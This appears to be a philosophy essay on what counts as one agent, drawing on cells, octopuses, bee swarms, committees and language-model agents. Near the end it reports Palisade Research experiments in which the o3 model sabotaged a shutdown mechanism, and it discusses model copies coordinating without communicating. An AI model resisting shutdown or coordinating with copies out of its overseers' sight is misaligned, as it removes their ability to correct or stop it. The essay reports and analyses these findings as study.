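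One side of an embryo doesn't reflect on its motives, so these examples count against any version of the capacity criterion that makes reflection necessary for acting as one. But Levin's own account doesn't fit neatly under either criterion, because how far a self reaches depends partly on how quickly signals cross it and partly on how well it remembers and predicts. His measure also gives the size of a self but not the number of selves, since two identical robots would have light cones of the same size. Levin himself counts selves at every level, including a person, her organs and each of her cells.

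### Cancer as a smaller self

Levin sees cancer as the same process in reverse. A cell that loses its electrical links to its neighbours can no longer take part in the body's larger goals. It returns to the goals of a free-living cell, which are to divide as often as it can and move to wherever it can feed. Its self shrinks in space, from the whole body to a single cell, and also in time, because healthy tissues maintain a body for decades, while a tumour may kill its host, and therefore itself, within a year. On this account, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, since both look after themselves, but its self is much smaller.

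Some medical evidence fits this account. Most tumours that doctors treat make less of the proteins that form gap junctions, and mice that lack one of these proteins develop 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) reports a result that is harder to fit with this account. The researchers injected a human cancer-causing gene into one cell of a 16-cell frog embryo and later checked the tadpole for tumours. In some embryos, they also blocked gap junctions on the same side of the body as the cancer gene, on the opposite side or on both.

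Blocking the junctions reduced the number of tumours, whereas it should have increased it if isolation causes cancer. Tumour incidence fell by 6.6 per cent when the block was on the same side as the cancer gene, by 5.8 per cent when it was on both sides, and by 15.8 per cent when it was only on the opposite side. Adding junctions that always stay open, either on the opposite side or throughout the body, raised incidence by 6.4 to 11.4 per cent. The tumours also had working links to the rest of the body. When the researchers injected a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions, it spread from the tumour into healthy tissue in all five embryos they tested.

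In the earlier *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (2014), Chernet and Levin changed the voltage of cells instead of the links between them. When they gave cells far from the cancer gene an extra channel that made their insides more negative, 29.4 per cent fewer embryos developed tumour-like growths. With a different cancer gene, they changed the voltage by adding chloride to the water, and the number of embryos with growths fell by 37.5 per cent.

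Both experiments support Levin's claim that the rest of the body helps determine whether a cell forms a tumour. They don't support the idea that more communication makes a bigger self. A gap junction can carry a signal that encourages growth as easily as one that restrains it, so we can't infer from a link between cells that they are pursuing the same goal.

### Flatworms and their stem cells

Planarians are freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece in a few days. To do so, they have to signal to distant tissue that there is a wound. In one such signal, injured cells activate a protein called ERK, and the activity spreads from cell to cell as a wave. *Intercellular propagation of extracellular signal-regulated kinase activation*, a study of wounds in mouse skin, measured such a wave at 1.4 micrometres a minute, or 84 micrometres an hour. According to *ERK signaling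 waves via body-wall muscles guide planarian whole-body regeneration*, earlier reported speeds ranged from 10 to 100 micrometres an hour, but Fan and colleagues found that the wave in planarians travels at about a millimetre an hour.

This wave would travel the length of a one-centimetre worm in ten hours. At the speeds in the earlier reports, it would take between four days and six weeks, so it might arrive after the worm should have finished regrowing. Signals in a fast human nerve travel more than a hundred million times faster than the planarian wave, but ten hours is soon enough for a body that takes days to rebuild, as we would expect if what matters is delay relative to drift.

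Gap junctions provide a second route, and blocking them can change what the worm regrows. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes worms that regrew with two heads after a drug temporarily blocked their gap junctions. These worms regrew two heads again when experimenters cut them in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues. Levin thinks the cells have acquired a new target and work towards it just as they did the old one.

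Fields and Levin (2018), in *Are Planaria Individuals?*, conclude that a planarian that reproduces asexually is not a biological individual, even though it looks like one self. It has a brain and a pair of eyespots, and it crawls, feeds and heals as a unit. They define an individual, following David Queller and Joan Strassmann among others, as a living system with more internal cooperation and less internal conflict than either its components or any larger system that contains it.

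About a fifth of a planarian's cells are stem cells called neoblasts, the only cells in the worm that divide. The rest live for about a week before new ones replace them. Most animals start from a single fertilised egg, so their cells are close genetic copies of each other. Asexual planarians instead reproduce by splitting in two, and each half inherits a mixture of neoblasts with their accumulated mutations. In a laboratory colony descended from one worm over 20 years, researchers found mutations that alter proteins in 74 per cent of the predicted genes. Neoblasts in the same worm can therefore differ considerably, and a line that divides faster can spread at the expense of the others.

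A single transplanted neoblast can also regenerate an entire worm after radiation has killed all of the worm's own neoblasts. Fields and Levin conclude that the neoblasts are the individuals and that the worm's body is an environment they build for themselves. They compare a neoblast to a queen among her sterile workers, although a worm has many neoblasts, not all of them closely related.

Fields and Levin tested how much competition a body could survive by simulating lines of neoblasts spreading through a worm. The pattern could stay stable if the fitter lines had a 20 per cent advantage. At 60 per cent, some regions switched rapidly from one dominant line to another, or died. Fields and Levin infer that real worms must actively suppress competition between neoblasts, but nobody knows how worms suppress it well enough to keep the same anatomy for thousands of generations.

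### Whether cells have goals at all

Critics think biologists like Levin use words such as "goal" and "self" too loosely. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* reports a similar complaint, that "learning" and "memory" in organisms without neurons may mean something very different from what cognitive scientists study. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) find it unclear whether Levin thinks cells really have goals or only behave as if they did.

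To narrow the field, they propose imagining that something is moved from its place to a random spot elsewhere in its normal environment. It is a candidate for having goals if it could keep itself going and reproduce there, but not if it could survive only when someone fitted it back into the right place in a larger system. Bacteria pass this test, as do many cells within a body, most whole organisms and many insect colonies. Beekeepers, for example, move entire hives without harming them. Genes fail, as do most tissues and organs. Even a skin graft dies unless it connects to a blood supply.

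This test would remove organs from Levin's list of selves but leave many cells on it. We can't use it to count selves, because a breeding pair of foxes would also survive the move and reproduce, and they are two agents. Bourrat and Barron don't claim that we can, since passing only makes something a candidate.

They also point out that goals depend on a time horizon. A cheetah's goal can legitimately be described as catching its prey or as leaving offspring. Similarly, in the days after a flatworm is injured, its neoblasts share the goal of restoring the body and coordinate soon enough to achieve it, but over many generations they compete to leave descendants. The worm can therefore be one agent when it heals or looks for food, even if Fields and Levin are right that it isn't an individual in the evolutionary sense.

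Levin defends goal language on practical grounds. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) say that a system has a goal whenever we can predict and control it well with the tools of control theory or behavioural science. By this standard, even a household thermostat is an agent. They mention experiments in which a simple trigger led cells to build a whole eye without the experimenters directing each cell. An engineer who can leave the details to the cells has good reason to describe them as pursuing a goal.

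As with Dennett's intentional stance, such success helps less with counting selves. Levin and Resnik say that detecting agency depends on the observer and on the observer's skill in choosing the right tools. But the number of agents in a body shouldn't depend on how skilled the observer is.

### What an octopus leaves to its arms

Octopuses have a capable central brain, but most of their neurons are outside it. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* reports that about 330 million of an octopus's 500 million neurons are in the peripheral nervous system. Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2024) report in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* that the nerve cords running down the eight arms together contain four times as many neurons as the central brain.

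A severed octopus arm can still reach, probe, grip with its suckers and recoil from something unpleasant. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* notes that its movements resemble those of an attached arm. A short burst of electrical pulses to the nerve cord of a severed arm makes it extend in the usual way, with a bend travelling along it.

The brain seems to choose the behaviour and leave the details of the movement to the arms. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* explains that the brain has to control only three or four quantities when the animal reaches for something. Two set the direction of the base of the arm, one controls the wave of stiffening that pushes the bend forward, and a fourth may control how far the arm stretches behind the bend. This fits Simon's idea that parts of a system can manage with summaries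 of each other, since the brain needs very little information to direct such a flexible limb and doesn't have to follow every sucker.

The arms' own circuits respond quickly. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* describes recordings from a detached arm, in which the number of nerve impulses in the first 100 milliseconds after a touch helped predict how the arm would move. An arm can therefore begin to react to a touch without waiting for a signal to travel to the brain and back.

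Under the speed criterion, this division of labour allows the link between brain and arm to be slower than the loops inside the arm. The brain might choose which crevice to search, while the arm handles whatever moves inside it. Brain and arms also share a goal in the relevant sense, because an arm that catches a crab brings it to the mouth, and the one digestive system feeds the whole animal. The octopus seems to be one agent because its arms handle the urgent details and the brain's slower decisions still arrive in time.

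The octopus is a harder case for the capacity criterion. Sidney Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, describes experiments in which researchers stimulated the highest movement centres of the octopus brain. This made several arms perform the same movement, but the researchers couldn't make one particular arm move by itself. She reports that the brain has no point-for-point map of the body and probably represents types of movement instead. If being one self required a detailed model of one's own body, an octopus would meet that requirement poorly, however clever it was. A defender of the criterion could accept a rougher model that represents what the animal can do but not where each part of its body is.

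A severed octopus arm's abilities are weak evidence that it was a separate agent before the cut. A vertebrate's spinal cord can also produce walking rhythms and pull a limb away from harm with little help from the brain, yet people don't usually count a person's spinal cord as a second self. Stronger evidence would be an attached arm that kept trying to reach something the rest of the animal was trying to avoid.

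Peter Godfrey-Smith takes a middle position in *Other Minds* (2016). He compares the central brain to a conductor of jazz musicians, who improvise and accept only limited direction. He suggests that, from the brain's point of view, the arms are partly self and partly agents of their own. Carls-Diamante focuses more on experience and explores the possibility that an octopus arm has subjective experience of its own, in addition to the octopus's.

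These views are compatible, because an animal could act as one agent even if some of its parts had experiences that the brain did not share. Tim Bayne's suggestion that intentional action can be evidence of consciousness doesn't settle whether octopus arms have such experiences. The recoil of a severed arm looks more like a person jerking a hand back from a stove than like a lioness tracking a gazelle. Searching a crevice for food is a better candidate for intentional action, but in an intact octopus it is hard to tell how much of the intention belongs to the arm.

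### How a swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony divides, thousands of bees leave with the queen and need a new home. Scouts look for suitable cavities and advertise what they find with a *waggle dance*, which indicates the direction and distance of a site. They dance more intensely for better sites, so more scouts inspect those sites. Most bees in the swarm never visit any site, and *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* of human teams notes that most of the others visit only one.

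Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman tested how good these choices are in *Nest-site selection in honey bees* (2001). In each of five trials, they offered a swarm five nest boxes, four of medium quality and one clearly better. The swarms chose the best box in four of the five trials, a result that random choice would match or beat less than 1% of the time. Scouts returning from the best box performed more waggle runs in each dance, so the swarms compared the boxes largely through how many bees each one attracted.

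A swarm also has to avoid getting stuck between two good sites. A scout that meets a bee dancing for a rival site may give that bee a *stop signal*. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that one signal usually causes only a brief pause, but many together reduce recruitment. In the model used in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a bee that receives several signals becomes uncommitted again. The swarm has decided once a quorum of bees supports the same site.

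The stop signals seem even-handed, so it may be surprising that they help to break a tie. We can see why from the equations in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*. Suppose two sites are equally good, and let *D* be the difference between the shares of scouts committed to each. Let *U* be the share of uncommitted scouts. Bees discover both sites at the same rate, so discovery doesn't change the difference. Stop signals don't change it directly either, because meetings between the two camps cost each camp the same number of bees. That leaves recruitment, with strength *r*, and bees giving up on a site, at rate *a*:

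> *D*′ = (*r* × *U* − *a*) × *D*

A small lead grows if *r* × *U* is larger than *a*, and shrinks if it is smaller. Suppose, using invented rates, that *r* is 3 per hour, *a* is 0.78 per hour, and scouts discover each site at a rate of 0.36 per hour. Without stop signals, the model settles with 40 per cent of scouts committed to each site and 20 per cent uncommitted. *r* × *U* is then 0.6, so a small lead shrinks at 18 per cent an hour and the swarm remains divided. With stop signals as strong as recruitment, the two sites balance at 30 per cent each, with 40 per cent uncommitted. This raises *r* × *U* to 1.2, so a small lead grows at 42 per cent an hour and doubles in about an hour and forty minutes. The lead grows because stop signals leave more scouts uncommitted, and the larger group recruits more of them.

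House-hunting ants of the genus *Temnothorax* use a different method. An ant that has found a possible nest leads one nestmate there at a time, and waits longer before doing so if the nest is poor. When enough ants are recruiting to one site, they switch to carrying nestmates there, which is much faster and soon makes that site dominant. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* reports that colonies choose the best available option within a few hours, usually without relying on ants that have seen more than one site. Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, whom Matthews (2023) quotes in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, say of colony life in general that nothing in a worker ant's brain represents a blueprint of the social order.

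The colony as a whole can therefore compare nests even when very few of its members do. If comparing options is enough, a swarm or ant colony meets the capacity criterion. In this respect, a house-hunting swarm has more cognitive capacity than the termite mound Dennett describes. Like Ismael's Supreme Court, it has a procedure that turns many opinions into one position, and it then flies to the chosen site. But the procedure doesn't require the swarm to represent itself or evaluate its preference for dry cavities. If reflection is necessary for being one self, the swarm is not one self, even though its members resolve their disagreement and move into one nest.

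Each bee also remains an agent in her own right, able to navigate, feed herself and fly home alone. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* observes that a single bee looks like an individual and that, in a way, the whole colony does too. The speed criterion is consistent with this, because a bee's wings and eyes have to work together within fractions of a second, while the members of a swarm have hours to agree on a nest.

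### Slow decisions in a changing world

A few hours is fast enough for choosing a nest because a hollow tree changes little between morning and evening, but flowers change sooner. Suppose a colony needs three hours to move its foragers from one patch to another once the second becomes better. If the better patch changes every two days, the foragers are behind for 3 hours in every 48, or about 6 per cent of the time. If it changes every three hours, they finish moving to each patch just as the other becomes better.

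So slow coordination can be enough if it is reliable and the conditions the colony tracks change even more slowly. How the bees influence each other also matters. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* models a colony choosing between two feeders whose quality changes, and compares four ways bees could discourage one another. In one, a bee from the better feeder persuades a bee from the worse one to switch. In another, when two foragers meet, one stops foraging, regardless of which feeder it was using. The choice between these rules strongly affects how well the simulated colony adapts to change, even though the bees share information about the same feeders under both. The first rule moves bees directly to the better feeder, while the second also removes some bees from it.

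A colony has much less time to respond to danger. If something attacks a forager at a flower, she flies home and gives stop signals to bees dancing for that place. Her warning can keep the colony from sending more foragers into danger over the next hour, but it can't reach the bees already there. While she flies home, each of them has to notice the attacker and escape by herself.

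## Groups of people and machines built from many agents

A committee, like a honeybee swarm, has to settle disagreements among members who could each act alone. But committee members also give reasons, so a committee can contradict itself in a way that a swarm can't. If a town council rejects a ferry because the river is too shallow and a bridge because the river is too deep, residents will object to the contradiction.

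### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose three engineers now run the reservoir and vote by post. They have agreed to lower the water before winter if the spillway is weak and a wet winter is likely, and otherwise to leave it alone.

| Engineer | Is the spillway weak? | Is a wet winter likely? | Lower the water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
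| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each engineer's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If the panel votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, it lowers the water against the wishes of two of its three members. If it votes only on the conclusion, it leaves the water where it is and has no agreed reason to give the town. The same opinions can therefore lead to either decision, depending on how the panel votes.

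Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are linked like the engineers' three, no voting procedure can meet four requirements at once: accepting any consistent opinions the members hold, giving every member equal weight, settling every question by the same rule, and always producing a complete and consistent set of answers. Voting on the conditions first works only because it settles the conclusion by a different rule.

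In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that some groups are agents in their own right. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, summarise the requirements as states that represent the world, states that motivate the group, and a capacity to process both. The group's members may not share its beliefs or desires. The dilemma supports this last point, because an agent has to keep its judgments consistent enough to act on them, and a group can do that only by sometimes overriding the majority view on a particular question. List and Pettit also describe a procedure in which members vote provisionally, check the result against the group's earlier judgments, and reconsider if the two conflict. A group that does this is examining its own opinions, so their account can be read as a version of the claim that capacity is sufficient.

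The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that saying a group believes something is shorthand for saying that its members do. That works for "the panel thinks the spillway is weak", since two of the three engineers think so. But suppose the engineers add a third condition, that farmers downstream can spare the water. Ana doubts only that the farmers can spare it, Ben doubts only the wet winter, and Carla doubts only the weak spillway. Every condition passes two votes to one, so the panel lowers the water, although all three engineers think it shouldn't. On Quinton's view, saying that the panel thinks it should lower the water would mean that its members think so, and none of them does.

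This example doesn't rule out a more careful version, in which "The panel has decided to lower the water" could be short for a longer account of how the engineers voted and which rule they had accepted. List and Pettit can accept this, because they hold that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes taken together. But the longer account doesn't show that the panel isn't an agent, just as a complete account of someone's neurons wouldn't show that she isn't one.

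I find a doubt about enforcement more serious. If Ben shuts the gates whenever a vote goes against him, the panel's recorded judgments may be perfectly consistent even though Ben controls the reservoir.

### A government seven weeks from its army

List and Pettit's requirements set no time limit, so a panel that votes by post could meet them all and still be too slow to manage a flood. Governments once faced this problem on a much larger scale. On 24 December 1814, British and American negotiators in Ghent signed a treaty to end the War of 1812. Each side would return the territory it had taken, and the fighting would stop once both governments had ratified. The text reached New York by ship on 11 February, seven weeks later. On 8 January, before it arrived, a British army attacked New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. Even if the attack had succeeded, the treaty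 would have required Britain to return the city.

The soldiers hadn't disobeyed anyone, since the treaty was not yet in force. The government hadn't reasoned badly either. It had negotiated for months and revised its demands as it went. But a message took about seven weeks to reach a general in the field, who had to make decisions every day. That delay was tolerable for fighting or settling a war that lasted more than two and a half years, but far too long for avoiding the waste of an army once peace was agreed. Under the speed criterion, Britain was one agent for the first purpose but not for the second.

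Korsgaard's point about the authority of a state explains why the attack was Britain's act, but not how Britain came to fight for something it had just agreed to give up.

The negotiators knew about the delay and allowed for it in the treaty. Ships captured off most of the North American coast had to go back to their owners if they were taken more than 12 days after ratification. The allowance was 30 days for the rest of the North Atlantic and 120 days for the most distant seas. Even 120 days wasn't always enough. On 30 June 1815, 133 days after the two governments exchanged ratifications, the American warship *Peacock* attacked the *Nautilus*, a ship of the East India Company, near Java. The British officers had told the American captain before he fired that the war was over, but he had no reason to trust them and suspected a trick. He released the ship only after he had seen proof.

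Slow institutions usually cope by letting people on the scene decide. A government can choose its general, tell him what it wants and punish him afterwards, but it leaves the details to him, much as an octopus's brain leaves them to an arm. This keeps the institution's parts working towards the same goals only while the instructions fit the circumstances.

### When one agent can stand in for several

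Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test for collective agency that doesn't require examining a group's internal workings. They count a group as one agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts what it does, including what it would do if conditions changed. They mainly worry that simple AI systems might unintentionally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has.

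In their models, each event is a variable, and so is the rule that produces it. For example, a player's move is one variable and her strategy is another. A strategy belongs to an agent if it is one that a rational player with a certain goal would choose, whatever the other rules are. Almost any strategy meets this definition, because a player who is indifferent to every outcome is rational whatever she does. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if changing the other rules sometimes changes its behaviour.

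To test a group, we build a second, simpler model with one agent in the group's place. We also need two translations. One, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. The other, ω, does the same for interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the rules. The simple model is valid if this holds for every intervention *y* that ω can translate:

> τ(outcomes of the detailed model after *y*) = outcomes of the simple model after ω(*y*)

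"Outcomes" here means all the probability distributions that can result when every strategy fits the others. The answer must be the same whether we change something about the members and then summarise the result, or summarise the change first and then work out what a single agent would do. A *strong* abstraction also requires every intervention in the simple model to correspond to one in the detailed model.

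The main example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is to predict accurately. The actor picks whichever action the critic scores highest. Neither part has reward as its goal, yet the program as a whole seems to seek reward.

For example, suppose a machine can turn left or right and ends up in either a light room or a dark one. It reaches the light room 20 per cent of the time when it turns left and 90 per cent of the time when it turns right. It gets a reward on 60 per cent of visits to the light room and 10 per cent of visits to the dark one. An accurate critic scores left at 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.20, and right at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.55, so the actor turns right. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms, the scores become 0.50 and 0.15, and the actor turns left. A single reward-maximizing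 agent would make the same choice as the actor in each case. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that their choices match for any probabilities, so the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the actor and critic.

The condition has no term for latency, bandwidth or deadlines. The models describe equilibria, in which every part has already adjusted to the others, and Jørgensen and colleagues point out that they don't naturally capture the learning that leads to an equilibrium. But a real critic needs time to learn that the rewards have changed. Suppose it needs 1,000 trials, during which the actor keeps turning right. The single-agent model is then wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time if the rewards swap every million trials, but if they swap every 1,000, the machine is always looking for the reward in the wrong room. So the condition can omit speed only because it assumes that the parts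 settle before anything else changes, which is roughly what the speed criterion requires.

### Shared goals, fixed plans and random dictators

Agents can want the same thing and still fail the test. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 for both. But if two separate agents have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. The detailed model has two possible outcomes and the simple one has only one, so the pair is not a collective agent.

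The result changes if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick 1, and the pair passes. Only the way the agents reason about each other has changed, while their goals and the speed of the link between them are the same. This is one of the clearest cases in which cognition alone determines whether two agents count as one.

Another result is that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction if its members' strategies stay the same whatever else changes and the simple model keeps all the information on which they act. This applies to the two probes that map the sky from a plan made before launch. In a model that starts at launch, nothing that happens can change either probe's strategy, so neither the pair nor either probe alone is a non-trivial agent. If the model starts earlier and includes engineers who would have planned differently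 for a different sky, the engineering team may be the agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely groups approximate single agents. They simulated 1,000 citizens divided among five countries, with each country voting on how much to pollute. A citizen gains *aq* − *bq*² from her own country's pollution *q* and loses *dQ*² from the world's total *Q*, where *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. The simple model gives each country one set of these numbers, as if it were a single citizen. They changed how much citizens valued pollution and trained a neural network to translate those changes into changes in the countries' preferences. They then tested its predictions on 500 new cases against a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the changes.

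| How each country decides | Error of single-agent model | Error of baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total benefit, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Adding up the citizens' preferences was bound to do well, because it gives a formula of exactly the form that the simple model uses. The median vote is a better test, and the countries that used it still behaved much like single agents. Under a random dictator, a country does exactly what one person wants on any one occasion, so it is then about as unified as it can be. But the next draw brings a different person with different wishes, and no fixed set of national preferences predicts the results.

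### What the whole wants from its parts

In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks for a more ambitious theory that covers agents made of agents at any number of levels. Like Jørgensen and colleagues, he treats a group as an agent when it is useful to predict its behaviour from beliefs and goals. He wants the theory to represent a company and its employees as the same type of mathematical object, which he thinks existing theories rarely do. Voting theory, for instance, starts with agents but produces a decision or a contract rather than another agent.

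Kulveit also wants the theory to describe influence in both directions between a group and its members. A company may want its employees to be more loyal, and a country may want its citizens to be more patriotic. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of a cult, where this influence goes wrong and members lose some of their own agency to the group. The loss is hard to express in terms of preferences, because the members now want what the cult wants and will say so if asked. A good family, by contrast, leaves its members more able to pursue their own goals.

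The causal test partly meets the first of these demands, since its collective agent is the same kind of thing as the agents it replaces. But because the collective agent replaces its members, a model that represents a cult as one agent cannot show how the cult changes them. The test checks only whether a group acts as one, so a cult and a happy family would both pass if they behaved consistently. It does not address Kulveit's question of what members lose through that unity.

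A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* offers a small model in which two players can each act on purpose while the pair does not. Each player chooses heads, chooses tails or flips a coin. A player may have a good reason to flip, such as being unpredictable to an opponent. But if both flip, the pair produces all four combinations equally often, and no goal would make that the only best choice for a single agent.

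### Copies of one model

Software built from language models makes these questions harder because its parts are easy to copy. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns text into more text. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes how a program makes an agent from a model by giving it a prompt that states what the agent is and should do. The program then adds the results of each step, sometimes condensed to save space, to the text for the next step. The surrounding software, often called a harness, also runs tools, stores memories and handles errors.

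*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno) describes how current harnesses assemble temporary groups of such agents, which criticise and refine each other's work and then disband. Many of the agents have little autonomy, because one central program coordinates the whole job. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 subordinate agents.

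Copies of a model resemble each other without exchanging anything. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares them to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. A cutting planted in another state would have the same genes but no connection to the roots. Two copies of a model are like the grove and that cutting. If a user tells one copy that her flight has been cancelled, the other won't have that information unless a program passes it on.

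Resemblance can still help copies coordinate. Two copies told separately to pick a meeting place in Paris may well both pick the Eiffel Tower. Kulveit suggests that a model could also treat its own likely choice as evidence of what similar models will choose, so that all of them act together without communicating. In the delay model, this works like the ships' chart, because it lets each part allow for what the other will do. But language models choose their words partly at random, and one copy can't predict another's random choices. Resemblance can even cause conflict. If two copies find the same two faults in a program, both may start on the worse one and overwrite each other's repairs. A single bit of communication, telling one copy to take the other fault, would prevent this.

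The same model helps to show how long copies can go without communicating. Kulveit told Filan that language models lacked a fast loop between acting and learning, since their weights don't change as they work. Copies with frozen weights will still have the same weights after a year, but their contexts begin to differ as soon as one copy reads something the others haven't. Suppose 17 copies each edit a shared program every 30 seconds and a coordinator reviews their work once an hour. They make 2,040 edits between reviews, so the coordinator is in much the same position as the government in London. An hourly review may still be enough if each copy has its own section of the program, because few of the edits will clash.

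Kulveit also considers whether different companies' models, trained on similar data in similar ways, might together act as a loose superorganism. He compares them to European colonists, who transformed continents without a common plan. But an effect that large doesn't require a collective agent. A better sign of one would be if the other models pushed harder to compensate when one company retrained its model to stop pushing in some direction. It would then begin to make sense to speak of a shared goal.

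### One interface, many processes

Users often can't tell how many processes are answering them. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, looked like one contestant, but Boer and Sileno explain that its components generated rival answers and competed for selection. Arbel and colleagues point out that today even a single conversation with one model can move between many chips in different parts of the world.

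The philosopher David Chalmers compares this to an online shopping cart. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his argument that the cart is a real, persisting thing that customers can rely on, even though several machines maintain it and none contains it alone. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers applies the idea to chatbots. He argues that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account concentrates on the machinery and leaves out experience. That is a fair objection to a theory of consciousness, but the conversation is a sensible place to start when counting agents, because information passes along it from one step to the next.

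Counting AI agents is harder when conversations start other conversations. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user whose assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve her internet connection. In a simplified version of their story, the copies also consult one agent that runs on another company's model. The number of AI agents then depends on what we count.

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Apps the user talks to | 1 |
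| Trained models | 2 |
| Running conversations | 19 |
| Coherent sets of goals | 1 if all of them pursue her request, otherwise more |

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways of framing an AI self: as the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a model together with its surrounding software. It also contrasts two ways of counting by persona, the character that a model adopts. On the *instance-persona* view, a friendly assistant in two separate conversations is two candidate minds, and if the model starts role-playing a pirate in one of them, there may be a third. On the *model-persona* view, the friendly assistant is one candidate across both conversations, as long as the same model produces it.

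AI characters and models don't correspond one to one, either. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch as saying that ten underlying systems might together produce one user's AI "friend" while also producing millions of characters for other people.

### Whether such agents have stable boundaries

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built from language models are not normal agents, because it is hard to tell which agent is which. Their four conditions are that we can distinguish an agent from its surroundings and from other agents, follow it through a session, recognise it again in a later session, and describe it without contradiction. A body and a unified mind make this easy for a human being, and the law makes it easy for a company.

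Language models undermine all four, they argue. A model stores nothing from one exchange to the next. It can answer the same question differently each time, and a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. Everything the agent perceives or does must also pass through text. Extra memory helps, but in their view it only gives the model more text to read, so the agent's identity depends on how someone has organised its files. If two agents use the same model and have partly overlapping memories, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system.

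The argument is strongest against the view that the model itself is the agent. It is weaker against the view that the agent is the whole arrangement of model, prompt, memory and tools, because that arrangement carries information forward. Arbel and colleagues (early 2026) cite systems that complete software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. A system could not do that if it lost its goals between steps. Perrier and Bennett accept that adding prompts, memory and tools makes agents more reliable, and they treat the remaining instability as something to measure case by case.

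The overlapping memories are a problem mainly for counting agents by what they store. Suppose a firm has one agent that books travel and another that approves expenses, both using the same model and staff records. If the expenses agent rejects a hotel that the travel agent booked, and the travel agent then looks for a cheaper one, each has influenced the other. But the firm may have set them up to disagree, as it would with two human employees. To decide whether they are one agent, we would have to know whether they are jointly correcting departures from one goal or each enforcing its own, and we can't learn that from the files they share.

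Arbel and colleagues also count agents by their goals. They define an agent as an entity, or a collection of entities, that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals, and they leave consciousness aside. They admit that this definition is hard to apply, since two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. They therefore propose a legal solution, the "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. Only actions that carry the corporation's digital certificate would count as its own. The AI managers would need the corporation's money, which would give them a reason to share control only with systems with the same goals. They argue that each corporation would eventually have one coherent set of goals, and that courts could penalise it like any other company.

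This would create boundaries where nobody can find any, as Korsgaard's constitutions do. But the managers can choose suitable partners only if they already have goals and can recognise goals in others. Rovane's account of group persons faced a similar problem, since somebody has to make the commitment that creates the person. The proposal may still work in practice because the managers could start with rough and partly conflicting goals. Corporations run by incompatible systems would also tend to fail.

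Copies of an agent can have the same goal and still compete, if the goal refers to the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues distinguish wanting the user to get help from wanting to be the one who helps her. Copies with the first goal can share the work, and it doesn't matter which of them finishes it, while copies with the second compete to be the one who helps.

Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research that give some evidence of how models treat their copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instruction said to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". When the researchers told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, those that already resisted did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies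 as they care about themselves. The more dramatic prompt may also explain the increase. Either way, the researchers changed the models' behavior by changing a sentence about what "you" referred to, without altering the weights or the speed of any link.

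## Being one agent over time

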